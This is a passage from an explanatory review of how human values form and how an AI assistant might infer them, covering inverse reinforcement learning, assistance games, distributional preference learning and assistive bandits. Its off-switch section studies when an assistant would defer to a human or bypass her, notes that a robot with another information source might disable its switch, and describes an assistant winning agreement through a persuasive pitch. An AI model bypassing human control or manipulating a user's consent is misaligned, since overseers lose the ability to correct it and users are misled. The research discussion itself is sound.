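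The Amsterdam snack experiment fits this model, but a β of 0.6 is low compared with some estimates. *Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015) estimated a β of about 0.97 for choices about money and 0.9 for choices about when to do tedious tasks. With a β of 0.9, Alice would choose something worth 10 today over something tomorrow only if tomorrow's option was worth less than about 11.1. Participants with more present bias about the tasks were also more likely to want a device that held them to their earlier plan. Alice's request that her assistant refuse unhealthy orders is such a device.

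### From likings to values

In all five models, Alice can switch from salad to fries while her reward function stays the same. The models change her estimate of a food's worth, her bodily needs, the scale she judges by, or the weight she gives to tonight. Choosing the fries may also make them slightly more appealing, as the controlled free-choice experiments suggest. These are mostly changes in what she likes or wants to eat. None of the models yet explains why someone comes to care about honesty, her family's recipes, or being a person who doesn't fuss over food.

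Juechems and Summerfield point out in *Where does value come from?* that an animal's brain has to generate its own reward function, because nobody supplies one. They discuss theories in which animals keep track of their current and desired internal states and try to reduce the distance between them on several dimensions. This extends the homeostatic idea beyond food. If Alice can run four kilometres and wants to run ten, getting to five is rewarding because it reduces the distance to her goal.

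On this view, Alice's values would change when she acquires a new goal. But de Font Reaulx objects, in a set of lecture slides, that the view doesn't easily explain where goals come from. Acquiring a goal seems to be a kind of learning, and learning needs a target to optimise. Goals were supposed to be those targets, so acquiring one would require already having another. A theorist can stop this regress by making some goals innate, but then has to explain how people who start with goals like avoiding thirst and pain come to want to run ten kilometres.

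Sotala proposes that values are concepts. When several situations have led to reward, a person forms a concept that covers them and attaches the good feeling to it, and so comes to value it for its own sake. If Alice's best childhood evenings were home-cooked meals at a crowded table, she could come to value "eating together" even when the food is poor. Sotala thus ties a person's values closely to the value function of reinforcement learning, which on this account the brain stores as feelings.

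Sotala's account describes change better than a bare ranking of options does. In it, good or bad feeling spreads between related concepts, much as a learning agent passes value back from a state to those that lead to it. He gives the example of someone afraid of snakes who turns down trips to the zoo, then grows anxious about any occasion where someone might suggest one. He also points out that a ranking gives no guidance when the world changes. American law once gave landowners everything above their land, up to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes were invented, Congress and the Supreme Court decided that the airways were public. We can see why this was sensible only if we know what owning land was good for.

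The evidence supports only part of Sotala's account. He cites an Atari-playing AI system that learned to represent game states of similar value in similar ways, even when they looked different. This shows that grouping situations by reward is useful to a learner, but not that the learner, or a person, values the group for its own sake. Neuroscientists also distinguish wanting something from liking it, and a treatment can suppress one while leaving the other intact. Sotala bases his definition of values mainly on liking, because wanting without liking resembles compulsion, but he calls this choice a preliminary conjecture.

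A person's values may also show in how she divides up the possibilities. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that identifying values with either expected value or reward is incomplete. Someone who sorts dinners into "healthy" and "unhealthy" will learn different things from the same month of meals than someone who sorts them into "alone" and "with friends", even if both enjoy every meal equally.

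### Learning values from other people

Children learn much of what they care about from praise and disapproval, but praise usually stops when the parent leaves the room. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, ask why the behaviour doesn't stop too. Their answer is that the child learns to predict the caregiver's reactions and then rewards herself with the prediction. They write the learner's total reward as

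U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

where Rₑ comes from the environment, Rₛ is social reward, and Rᵢ is the internal reward that the learner generates. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when she is absent.

They tested the idea in a simulation. An agent moved around a grid five squares wide. Each step forward reduced its reward by 0.045, and a caregiver gave it 0.4 for reaching a green square. A four-step trip therefore had a net reward of 0.22 with the caregiver present and −0.18 without her. After 6,000 rounds, the caregiver left. An ordinary learning agent soon stopped going to the green square, as expected. An agent that had trained an internal model of the caregiver's rewards kept going there at the same rate as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

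The internal model also helped in new surroundings. Agents that had practised with one obstacle kept learning from their own internal rewards in grids with five, and did about as well as agents that still received feedback from the caregiver. In a related design, the caregiver rewarded the agent for clearing a boulder out of another player's way, and the agent internalised that too. But when Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave the internal model only a twelfth of the training data, the agent learned to move in loops. Its internal reward went up while it reached the green square less often. A person who had half-learned her parents' standards might similarly meet her own standard of being good while doing little that they would have praised.

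This mechanism is a better candidate for a change in values than hunger or habit, because the agent ends up with a new source of reward. It would also fit the Bennington graduates, who kept much of their college's politics for decades. But a simulation can only show that such a mechanism would work, and brains may do something else. The simulated agent is built to seek approval, and its internal model learns only from the caregiver, so the simulation covers how a child might acquire a value but not how an adult might later reject it.

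### Does reward reveal values or change them?

If Alice eats fries for a month and then finds that she cares less about her diet, she might say "I've changed" or "I never cared as much as I thought". Two accounts of reward from AI alignment researchers support different explanations.

People often say that they thought they wanted something and then found it dull. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, take such remarks to suggest that people hold beliefs about their values and revise them. On this view, the brain's reward signals are evidence about those values, and people weigh them as they would any other evidence.

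Their example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. Someone tastes it and enjoys it, so she concludes that she values it. Then she hears that it consists of ant larvae, feels revolted and lowers her estimate of how much she values it. Later she reflects that any insect in her mouth would revolt her, regardless of her values, and raises her estimate part of the way back. Statisticians call this explaining away. With invented numbers, suppose she starts with a 30% chance that she doesn't value the dish, and expects to feel revolted 90% of the time if she doesn't value it and 10% of the time if she does. Feeling revolted raises the 30% to 79%. If she knows that an insect reflex would by itself revolt her 80% of the time, the same feeling raises it only to 34%.

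*Valence & Normativity* (Byrnes, 2023) starts from "valence", a number the brain assigns to each thought that makes it attractive or unattractive. Innate drives, such as hunger, relief from pain and the wish for others' approval, set some valences directly. A learning process related to the prediction-error rule spreads these valences to thoughts that tend to come before or alongside. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the same picture as a mostly hardwired steering system whose rewards train a learning system. On this account, reward changes what a person wants, and she need not have settled underlying values to discover.

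Part of the disagreement is about words. Byrnes uses "desires" for what motivates people and prefers to keep "values" for what they say they value, which may have little influence on what they do. In his example, a smoker wants a cigarette but dislikes wanting it. She is attracted to the thought of smoking, but not to the thought of herself as a smoker. Talking about herself brings the second thought to mind, so she sincerely says that she values quitting, but still smokes. Wentworth and Lorell use "values" for a structure in the mind that can't be reliably inferred from what people say or do.

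They also disagree about whether reflection leads to any particular set of values. Byrnes sees no reason to expect it to. Once someone comes to like a certain way of thinking, such as trusting her gut, that liking affects every later step of her reflection, so the order of her experiences may determine which values she ends up with. People also differ in how strongly they feel each drive, so two people who reflected equally well could reach different conclusions.

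In a sequel, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell explain what they think people are learning about. Harry Potter doesn't exist, but readers can still discover things about him, because the books describe one fairly consistent boy. Similarly, a person has values to the extent that one consistent set of them compactly summarises her reward signals. If the signals look different before and after some point, as they may with age or pregnancy, her values changed. If she notices something that was in the signals all along, only her beliefs changed. Wentworth and Lorell accept that reward signals might have no such summary, in which case a sceptic about values would be right.

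The salt-deprived rats show how hard it can be to apply this test. A commenter on the sequel objected that although the rats' rewards for salt reversed, it seems more sensible to say they had valued a balanced body throughout. The reply was that if "a balanced body" best summarises all the signals, that is what the rats valued. This is similar to how Stigler and Becker keep tastes stable by adding something to the description. Requiring a compact summary limits how much anyone can add, but nobody has recorded a person's reward signals for long enough to find the shortest summary. Another comment raised drug use. Wentworth and Lorell treat a drug rush as a fault in the signal, like a television screen turning blue, but some users say they simply love the drug, and it may not be possible to tell who is right from the signals alone.

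An experiment could get closer to an answer by giving randomly chosen groups different experiences for some months, then letting everyone have all the experiences and reflect on them. If the groups came to agree, that would favour Wentworth and Lorell, while a lasting difference would favour Byrnes. Existing studies of food aversions address the narrower question of whether knowing the cause of a bad feeling cancels its effect. Bernstein (1978) gave children an unusual ice cream before chemotherapy that causes nausea, and they were much less likely to choose it later than children who had missed either the ice cream or the nausea. Bernstein and Webster (1980) found similar aversions in adult patients, who had good reason to blame the treatment. Explaining the feeling away evidently did not restore their liking for the ice cream, which is what we would expect from Byrnes's account. Wentworth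 and Lorell could reply that they only claimed people partly override such reactions, and that a patient who can no longer face one flavour may value good food as much as before.

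## How can a machine infer values it is unsure of, and what can behaviour not tell it?

Alice's assistant has to decide what to order tonight, whether or not anyone knows how her values came about. In the simplest version of this problem, her values are fixed and only the assistant's knowledge of them changes. Even then, the assistant could not learn some things about Alice by watching her, even if it watched for ever.

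### Updating a belief about Alice

Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. Their learner assigns a probability to every reward function a person might have and updates these probabilities each time the person acts.

Suppose the assistant considers only two possibilities. If Alice favours health, salad is worth 1 to her and fries 0. If she favours taste, it is the other way round. The assistant starts out 80% sure that she favours health, and it uses the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. Someone who favours health then orders fries with probability

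1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.27

and someone who favours taste orders them with probability 0.73. When Alice orders fries, the assistant's belief that she favours health falls to

(0.8 × 0.27) / (0.8 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.73) ≈ 0.60

A second order of fries lowers the assistant's probability for health to about 0.35. In odds, the assistant starts at 4 to 1 in favour of health. Each order of fries divides those odds by e, or about 2.7, and each salad multiplies them by the same amount. The belief therefore depends only on how many more salads than fries she has ordered, not on which came first. This makes the calculation suitable only for someone whose values are fixed.

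The assistant's belief also depends heavily on β. At β = 3, a single order of fries would lower that belief from 80% to 17%, because the assistant would expect Alice to make very few mistakes.

Keeping a probability for every candidate reward function takes a lot of computation in large problems. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) note in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that many popular methods instead find the one reward function that fits best, because this works better at scale. The result does not include a measure of how unsure the system should be.

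This loss makes no difference if the assistant must order now and will never learn anything more, because it can then replace its belief with an average. At 60% confidence, salad is worth 0.6 on average and fries 0.4, so the assistant should order salad, just as it would if those were the true values. Uncertainty affects what it should do when it can ask, wait or watch.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a game, also called an assistance game, in which a robot can learn what a human values while helping them. Both act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which comes from the human's reward function. Only the human knows this function, and it never changes. The robot's best policy therefore balances helping now against learning how to help later.

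The human may do best by choosing an option that teaches the assistant her values, even if she would enjoy another more. Suppose tonight's menu has a curry worth 11 to Alice and a salad worth 10, and that someone who favoured taste would also choose the curry. Tomorrow the assistant will order for her from another menu, with one healthy dish and one tasty dish. The right dish will be worth 10 to her and the wrong one nothing. If she takes the curry, the assistant learns nothing and, starting from even odds, gets tomorrow's meal right half the time, for an average total of 16. If she takes the salad, she loses a point tonight but shows the assistant that she favours health, so it gets tomorrow's meal right, for a total of 20.

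A robot using ordinary IRL would wrongly take her salad as a sign that she likes salad more than curry. In an assistance game, the robot allows that she may have chosen the salad to show it something.

These games are hard to solve. In the original method, the number of actions grew exponentially with the number of possible reward functions. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this factor by using the fact that the human already knows everything the robot is trying to learn. Their method also works for humans who are not perfectly rational. In the larger games they could now solve, the simulated human taught the robot through her actions, the robot interpreted them as teaching, and she ended up better off. These results don't show whether real people would teach their assistants this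 way.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a small assistance game to study when a machine would let a person stop it. In the game, a robot considering an action can take it without asking, switch itself off, or propose it and let the human decide.

Say the assistant is thinking of signing Alice up for a month of salad deliveries. It thinks there is a 60% chance that this is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Its options are worth

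- acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- stopping: 0
- deferring to Alice, if she knows what suits her: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because Alice agrees only when the deliveries are good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human, deferring is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for the human. A random shutdown, such as one caused by lightning, would bring no such benefit because it is no more likely when the plan is bad.

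The result changes if Alice makes mistakes. In the table below, the possible outcomes are still +10 and −20, but the assistant's confidence varies. In the last column, Alice gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time.

| Chance that the deliveries suit her | Act | Stop | Defer, if she never errs | Defer, if she errs 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 6.3 |
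| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 7.4 |

At 60% confidence, the assistant should still ask Alice unless she is wrong more than 43% of the time. At 90% confidence, it does better to sign her up without asking if she is wrong more than 18% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

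For a robot whose belief about the action's worth follows a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ², they derived a formula for the advantage of deferring over the next best option:

advantage = σ² × (how strongly the human's choice responds to the action's worth) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term grows as the robot becomes less certain and as the human becomes more discerning. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let a human with limited rationality send the machine a message about her preferences. They again found that the machine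 leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. The table shows that uncertainty alone isn't enough, since an assistant that is 90% confident may still bypass an unreliable Alice.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't rely on making a system as unsure as possible.

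Persuasion causes a different problem. Suppose the assistant can describe the deliveries so attractively that Alice agrees 95% of the time, whether or not they suit her. Her answer is then useless as evidence, and asking is worth 0.95 × (−2) = −1.9 instead of 6. If the assistant is maximising the deliveries' value to Alice, and her values are fixed, it should avoid this sales pitch. But if its training rewards her agreement, or if the pitch can change what she wants, the assistant may score higher by using it.

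The game also leaves out other ways of learning about Alice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had another source of information, it might have reason to disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. So the result that an uncertain machine will let us turn it off is limited to cases where the human is the best available source on what she wants and the machine knows this.

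### Hidden differences among raters

Chatbot developers usually infer one reward function from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. The developers ask users which answers they prefer. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less.

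Suppose 80% of the students are well off and the rest have low incomes. Suppose also that general advice is worth 1 to each well-off student and nothing to the others, while advice about the grant is worth 20 to each low-income student and nothing to the others. Averaged over all students, the grant advice is worth 4 and the general advice 0.8. But a comparison records only which answer a student prefers, and 80% of the comparisons favour general advice. A Boltzmann model fitted to them therefore scores general advice higher, by ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4.

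Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing information about each student's income "hidden context". They proved that when raters compare randomly chosen pairs, the usual fitting method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer. This rule gives raters a reason to lie, because someone who likes A best and sees B as its main rival can help A by claiming to prefer a third answer, C, to B, even though she thinks C is worse.

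Their alternative, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. Grant advice would get a wide range, mostly low but sometimes very high, showing developers that the data leaves out something that matters. They tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. The model wasn't told which judgements were which, but its scores were most uncertain where the two aims conflicted. Many jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, exploit this conflict. When the researchers penalised answers with uncertain scores, the model favoured jailbroken answers much less often.

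A range of scores shows that judgements differ, but not who disagrees or why. The differing judgements can even come from one person. Siththaranjan and colleagues count the date of a judgement as hidden context if the model ignores it. If Alice prefers salad at noon and fries at eleven at night, a model that doesn't record the time can't distinguish her from two people with fixed and opposite tastes.

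### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

More data would not remove every uncertainty about a person's values. Suppose Alice's fries arrive soggy half the time. They might be worth 5 to her whether crisp or soggy, or 10 when crisp and 0 when soggy. Both reward functions give an average of 5, so she would order equally often under either. If a faster courier delivers the fries crisp 90% of the time, they are worth 5 on average under the first reward function and 9 under the second, and we couldn't tell from her past orders which is right.

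Shifting rewards in time can also leave behaviour unchanged. Suppose Alice's discount factor γ is 0.9, and compare two reward functions that differ only in how they treat a visit to a restaurant. One adds nothing for the visit itself. The other adds 90 when she arrives and subtracts 100 one step later, when she leaves. Discounted to her arrival, the difference is 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so she would behave the same under both. But an assistant that planned with the second reward function and γ = 0.95 would calculate a difference of 90 − 0.95 × 100 = −5 and steer her away from restaurants for no good reason. Increasing the bonus and penalty in proportion would make this error arbitrarily large.

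In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that these two kinds of change are the only ones that leave a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour the same. The ambiguity does no harm while the assistant uses the reward function in the environment where it learned it, with the same discount factor, because all the candidate reward functions then rank policies the same way. If the environment or the discount factor changes even slightly, the inferred reward function is no longer guaranteed to lead to good choices. This is a problem because Ng and Russell preferred learning rewards to copying behaviour partly so that the result would carry over to new settings.

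The assistant would learn even less if Alice always picked the best option. It could tell that she prefers salad to fries, but not by how much. If her mistakes follow the Boltzmann rule, how often she picks fries shows how close the two options are in value to her.

### Goals or mistakes?

An assistant could reduce the ambiguity about soggy fries by watching Alice with several couriers. A deeper ambiguity remains, because the assistant has to work out both what she wants and how well she pursues it from her behaviour alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function and a planner, where the planner is everything that turns the reward function into behaviour, including the person's biases.

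For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Even if the assistant knew exactly what Alice would do in every situation, all the following pairs of planner and reward function would fit her behaviour equally well.

| What Alice wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Good health and some pleasure | Fairly well, though she gives in to temptation at night |
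| Nothing | By following a fixed script |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | As badly as possible |
| Poor health and no pleasure | By confusing good with bad, and then choosing as in the first row |

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this principle doesn't help here. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce Alice's behaviour, so none can be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. The three middle pairs in the table add almost nothing to that description, but the first adds a good deal because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it applies. The last pair is about as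 simple as the first, since a program can turn one into the other by putting a minus sign in front of both parts.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this mostly with informal arguments. One argument is that people disagree about which choices are rational, so a particular verdict contains information that isn't in the behaviour. The result also depends on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is very short. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss, because it requires only a language that can express a minus sign in little code.

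A designer can assume that people do better than chance by their own standards, which rules out the absurd explanation that Alice wants to be ill and keeps failing. But two plausible explanations can still fit all her orders. She may want health and slip at night, or she may want health by day and pleasure by night. The assistant should refuse the fries in the first case and perhaps order them in the second.

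Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra premises the assistant needs "normative assumptions". They compare the problem to Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. People clearly share some of these assumptions, since they often agree when they judge each other's motives. For example, the volunteers who watched the simulated diner walk into a donut store mostly gave the same three explanations. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite research that found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people sometimes change their minds about which choice is rational when they hear an argument. So a designer who builds in these assumptions has to decide whose to use.

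### What happens when the model of choice is wrong?

In practice, designers do make an assumption, usually the Boltzmann rule, so it matters how much harm a wrong assumption does. Skalse and Abate found that a wrong β does little harm, because with unlimited data it only scales the inferred rewards up or down. For example, if Alice orders fries instead of salad 12% of the time, a model with β = 1 infers that salad is worth 2 more than fries, and a model with β = 2 infers that it is worth 1 more, but both rank salad first.

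The rule can still identify the best policy if Alice's choices follow some other pattern, as long as she takes every option sometimes and the best one most often. But Skalse and Abate proved that any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward function at least half the greatest possible distance from the true one. The same is true of errors about how actions lead to outcomes. This matters for people with present bias, like Alice, because no single discount factor describes their choices.

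Alice chose fries over salad when she looked two days ahead, but not when she looked three. If the assistant wrongly thinks she is looking three days ahead, it can explain her choice of fries only by supposing that they are worth at least 12 to her tonight. They are really worth 10, so the assistant overestimates how much she likes fries because it overestimates how far ahead she looks.

*Human irrationality* (2021) reports the same mistake in simulations. A short-sighted agent went to a nearby reward because it couldn't see a better one further away, and a learner that assumed Boltzmann choice inferred that the nearby reward was almost as good. In these simulations, wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice harmed reward inference far more than the irrational behaviour did. When the learner had the correct model of the bias, irrationality sometimes helped it infer the reward.

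Hong and colleagues are more optimistic, although they too begin with a negative result. They proved that when actions vary continuously, for any set of observations there is a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose reward function the learner infers badly wrong. In their construction, this person departs from the model at exactly the actions the learner happened to see, which is unlikely in practice. They then proved that under a further condition, the average error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Roughly, the condition is that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. Many natural biases satisfy this condition, but they found a simple navigation task where it fails.

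They also tested this with a video game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad, and the learner has to infer the pad's position from how they fly. The ten players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then gradually changed the learner's model of the player from a near-perfect pilot to this policy. The estimate of the pad's position improved as the model changed, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a very large error in the estimate.

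Hong and colleagues derived a bound for wrong discount factors, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate. The results differ mostly because the proofs allow different reward functions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, and in their game the only unknown is the position of the pad. This excludes candidates like the one that adds 90 on arrival and subtracts 100 on departure. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function and consider the worst case. They object that several reward functions usually fit equally well, and that two reward functions can have similar numbers but recommend very different behaviour. However, some of their worst cases are unlikely. Their proof that tiny changes in observed behaviour can ruin the inference relies on people who are almost indifferent between all their options. Hong and colleagues' game is closer to an assistant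 choosing between five known meals than to one that tries to learn everything Alice cares about, which more closely resembles Skalse and Abate's setting.

### Adding assumptions and evidence

One way to handle these limits is to state the assumptions openly and accept a set of answers. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask designers to declare how far each person's behaviour might fall short of the best possible. Their method keeps every reward function consistent with those declarations. If a designer declares that Alice's month of meals was within 5% of the best she could have done, this rules out any reward function under which her choices fell further short, including the reversed one. Including more people can shrink the set of candidates but never enlarge it.

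The researchers tested the method on a map of 400 squares with 20 portals, each of which moved travellers to another square. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The researchers measured how far the truly best route fell short under the inferred reward function, with 0 being perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.39 to 0.04. With a standard method that assumes noisy but near-optimal behaviour, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.56 to 0.55, because that method gives high rewards to whatever people do often, and most demonstrators did most things wrong.

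Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model on arithmetic examples from five demonstrators, each of whom could use one of five tools correctly. The model ranked a fully correct answer above a slightly flawed one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the standard method.

These results depend on correct limits on people's mistakes. If the designer sets the limits too strictly, the method may exclude the true reward function. All the demonstrators must also share the same goal, which the students in the Pell Grant example did not. No limit on mistakes can rule out one of the absurd candidates, a reward function that makes every action equally rewarding, because all behaviour is perfect under it. Kim and colleagues rule it out by also assuming that some baseline policy is clearly worse than what the demonstrators do.

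Designers can also combine several kinds of evidence. After two orders of fries, the assistant is 35% sure that Alice favours health. Suppose she then says that her health matters most to her. If she is four times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, the assistant's confidence rises to 68%. But what people say is behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to it. The figure of four is an assumption about how honest Alice is and how well she knows herself.

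*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses both comparisons and demonstrations. Designers first name the values that matter in a setting. The method then learns a separate reward function for each value and the weight that each person gives it. This would let an assistant represent two people who agree about what is healthy but disagree about how much health matters. The researchers tested the method only in simulations, one about firefighting and one about choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. Learning the weights was harder on the roads because the values were correlated. If the fastest road is also the safest, taking it doesn't reveal whether a driver cares about speed or safety.

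A third approach is to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to use people's behaviour across many similar tasks to learn a model of how they choose, and then to infer their rewards from that model. They concluded that this is difficult without some prior knowledge of the biases, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. One way to supply that knowledge is to start from the Boltzmann rule and adjust it only as far as the data require. This should work best for people whose biases are mild and stay the same, and is less suited to someone who is still finding out what she likes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that if an observer assumes only that such a person's choices approach the best possible over time, it can count on learning only which option is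 best.

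## How can values be inferred from someone who is still learning or changing?

Most of the methods described so far assume Alice already knows what she likes. But when a new restaurant opens, her first orders are partly experiments, and an assistant that treats them as settled preferences will misjudge her tastes. Later, her tastes themselves may change, making even an accurate model of them out of date.

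### Helping someone who is finding out what she likes

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, modelled an assistant whose user has fixed tastes but is still discovering them. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or "arms", each with its own unknown average payout. The player has to divide her turns between trying arms to learn about them and playing the one that looks best. In the assistive version, Alice is the player and the arms are dishes. Each evening goes as follows:

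1. Alice asks for a dish, based on what she has eaten so far and how much she enjoyed it.
2. The assistant sees her request and orders either that dish or another one.
3. Alice eats what arrives and finds out how much she enjoys it. The assistant doesn't find out.

The usual measure of failure is regret, the total enjoyment Alice misses, on average, by not eating her best dish every evening.

If Alice already knew her tastes and only occasionally asked for the wrong dish, the assistant could order whichever dish she had requested most often. Chan and colleagues proved that total regret would then stay below a fixed limit, however many evenings went by. No strategy can guarantee this in an ordinary bandit, where the player has to discover the payouts herself.

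The same rule can fail permanently when the person is still learning. Suppose Alice knows that salad is worth 0.6 to her. Curry is new to her, and is worth 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its true average is 0.8. She tries the curry first out of curiosity, but after that she is greedy, meaning that she always asks for the dish with the best average so far. If her first curry is bad, which happens one time in five, its average is 0 and she asks for salad the next evening. The assistant has now seen one request for each dish, and if it breaks the tie in favour of the latest, it orders salad. Alice learns nothing more about curry, so she keeps asking for salad, and each request increases salad's lead in the assistant's count. From then on, she loses 0.2 an evening on average.

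Chan and colleagues proved that this can happen whenever a greedy learner has an assistant that copies her most frequent request. Random slips cancel out over time, but a learner's early bad luck affects what she tries next and therefore what she can learn.

The assistant can fix this by ordering each dish from time to time, whatever Alice asks for. It can do this less and less often, but must never stop. Her average for curry then approaches 0.8, she starts asking for it, and the assistant can copy her choice. This works for any learner who asks most often for the dish with the best average so far, and the assistant doesn't need to know how any dish tasted.

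In another version of the game, the assistant chooses each evening between ordering for Alice and letting her order. The researchers trained an assistant to do this by trial and error. It first ordered different dishes for her, then let her choose and watched, and finally ordered the dish she had settled on. An assistant trained with someone who already knew their own tastes skipped the first stage.

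### Why a poor learner can be easy to help

Suppose every meal is either good or bad, and Alice follows a crude rule that bandit researchers call "win-stay, lose-shift". After a good meal she asks for the same dish again, and after a bad one she switches to another dish at random. If one dish is good 80% of the time and the other 40%, she leaves the better dish after one meal in five and the worse dish after three in five. Without help, she would keep eating the worse dish a quarter of the time, because she bases each choice only on her last meal.

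With an assistant, however, her rule is useful because she asks for the same dish again if the last meal was good and a different one if it was bad. Her requests therefore give the assistant all the information she has, and it has a better memory. It can treat each request as a report on the last meal rather than an order, and choose the next dish using the best available bandit strategy. Chan and colleagues proved that such a team can do as well as the best possible learner.

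They tested this on simulated learners with four dishes and 50 meals. The team with the win-stay, lose-shift learner had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. The table shows how many more good meals each learner had with an assistant than without one. Negative numbers mean fewer good meals.

| How the learner chooses | Assistant has the right model of her learning | Assistant thinks she already knows her tastes |
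|---|---|---|
| Stays after a good meal, shifts after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Takes the best dish so far, but picks at random one time in ten | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Favours dishes that might turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Picks each dish as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Uses a nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

An assistant that did not account for the person's learning did harm in four cases out of five. The nearly optimal learner had nothing to gain from help, and did a little worse even when the assistant had the right model of her, because the training was imperfect. A team's regret depended largely on how much the learner's first five choices revealed about which dish was best, and was lower when they revealed more (a correlation of −0.82).

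Nobody knows which of these strategies, if any, describes real people, and an assistant that assumed the wrong one sometimes did harm too. The model also accounts only for how good the meals are. A real Alice might resent getting curry after asking for salad, even if she liked the curry.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) found that a learner can reveal more about her preferences than someone with settled habits. In the paper's simplest example, a person presses one of two buttons and gets an apple or a banana. Suppose the choice of button doesn't affect which fruit comes out. Someone who knows this presses at random and reveals nothing about her tastes. But a beginner credits the button with the result, so if she gets a banana and presses the same button again, she probably likes bananas.

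Observing someone learn can also resolve some ambiguity about their rewards that more data from an experienced person would not. The earlier reward function, for example, adds 90 when Alice arrives at a restaurant and subtracts 100 when she leaves. An experienced Alice would behave as if neither number were included. A beginner who had received the 90 but not yet learned to expect the loss might hurry back, and an observer could notice. Giles and Chan tested four reward functions that would all lead an experienced person to behave the same way. After 500 rounds with a learner who chose fairly reliably, the observer was almost certain which one was right.

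This advantage depends on the setting. In a small navigation task, the learner revealed more than the experienced person when choices were noisy, but less when choices were reliable. Inference also depends on correctly modelling whether the person is learning or experienced. After 181 journeys, an observer that modelled a learner as experienced, or the reverse, gave the true reward function a probability barely above the 4% expected from guessing among 25 possibilities. Observers that correctly modelled the person as learning, but were wrong about a detail of how she learned, mostly did much better. An observer that modelled a learner as experienced did worst on her earliest journeys, which supports the common approach of letting people practise before researchers start recording them.

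### How much can an observer recover?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked what an observer can guarantee if it only watches the learner. They used two models of learning.

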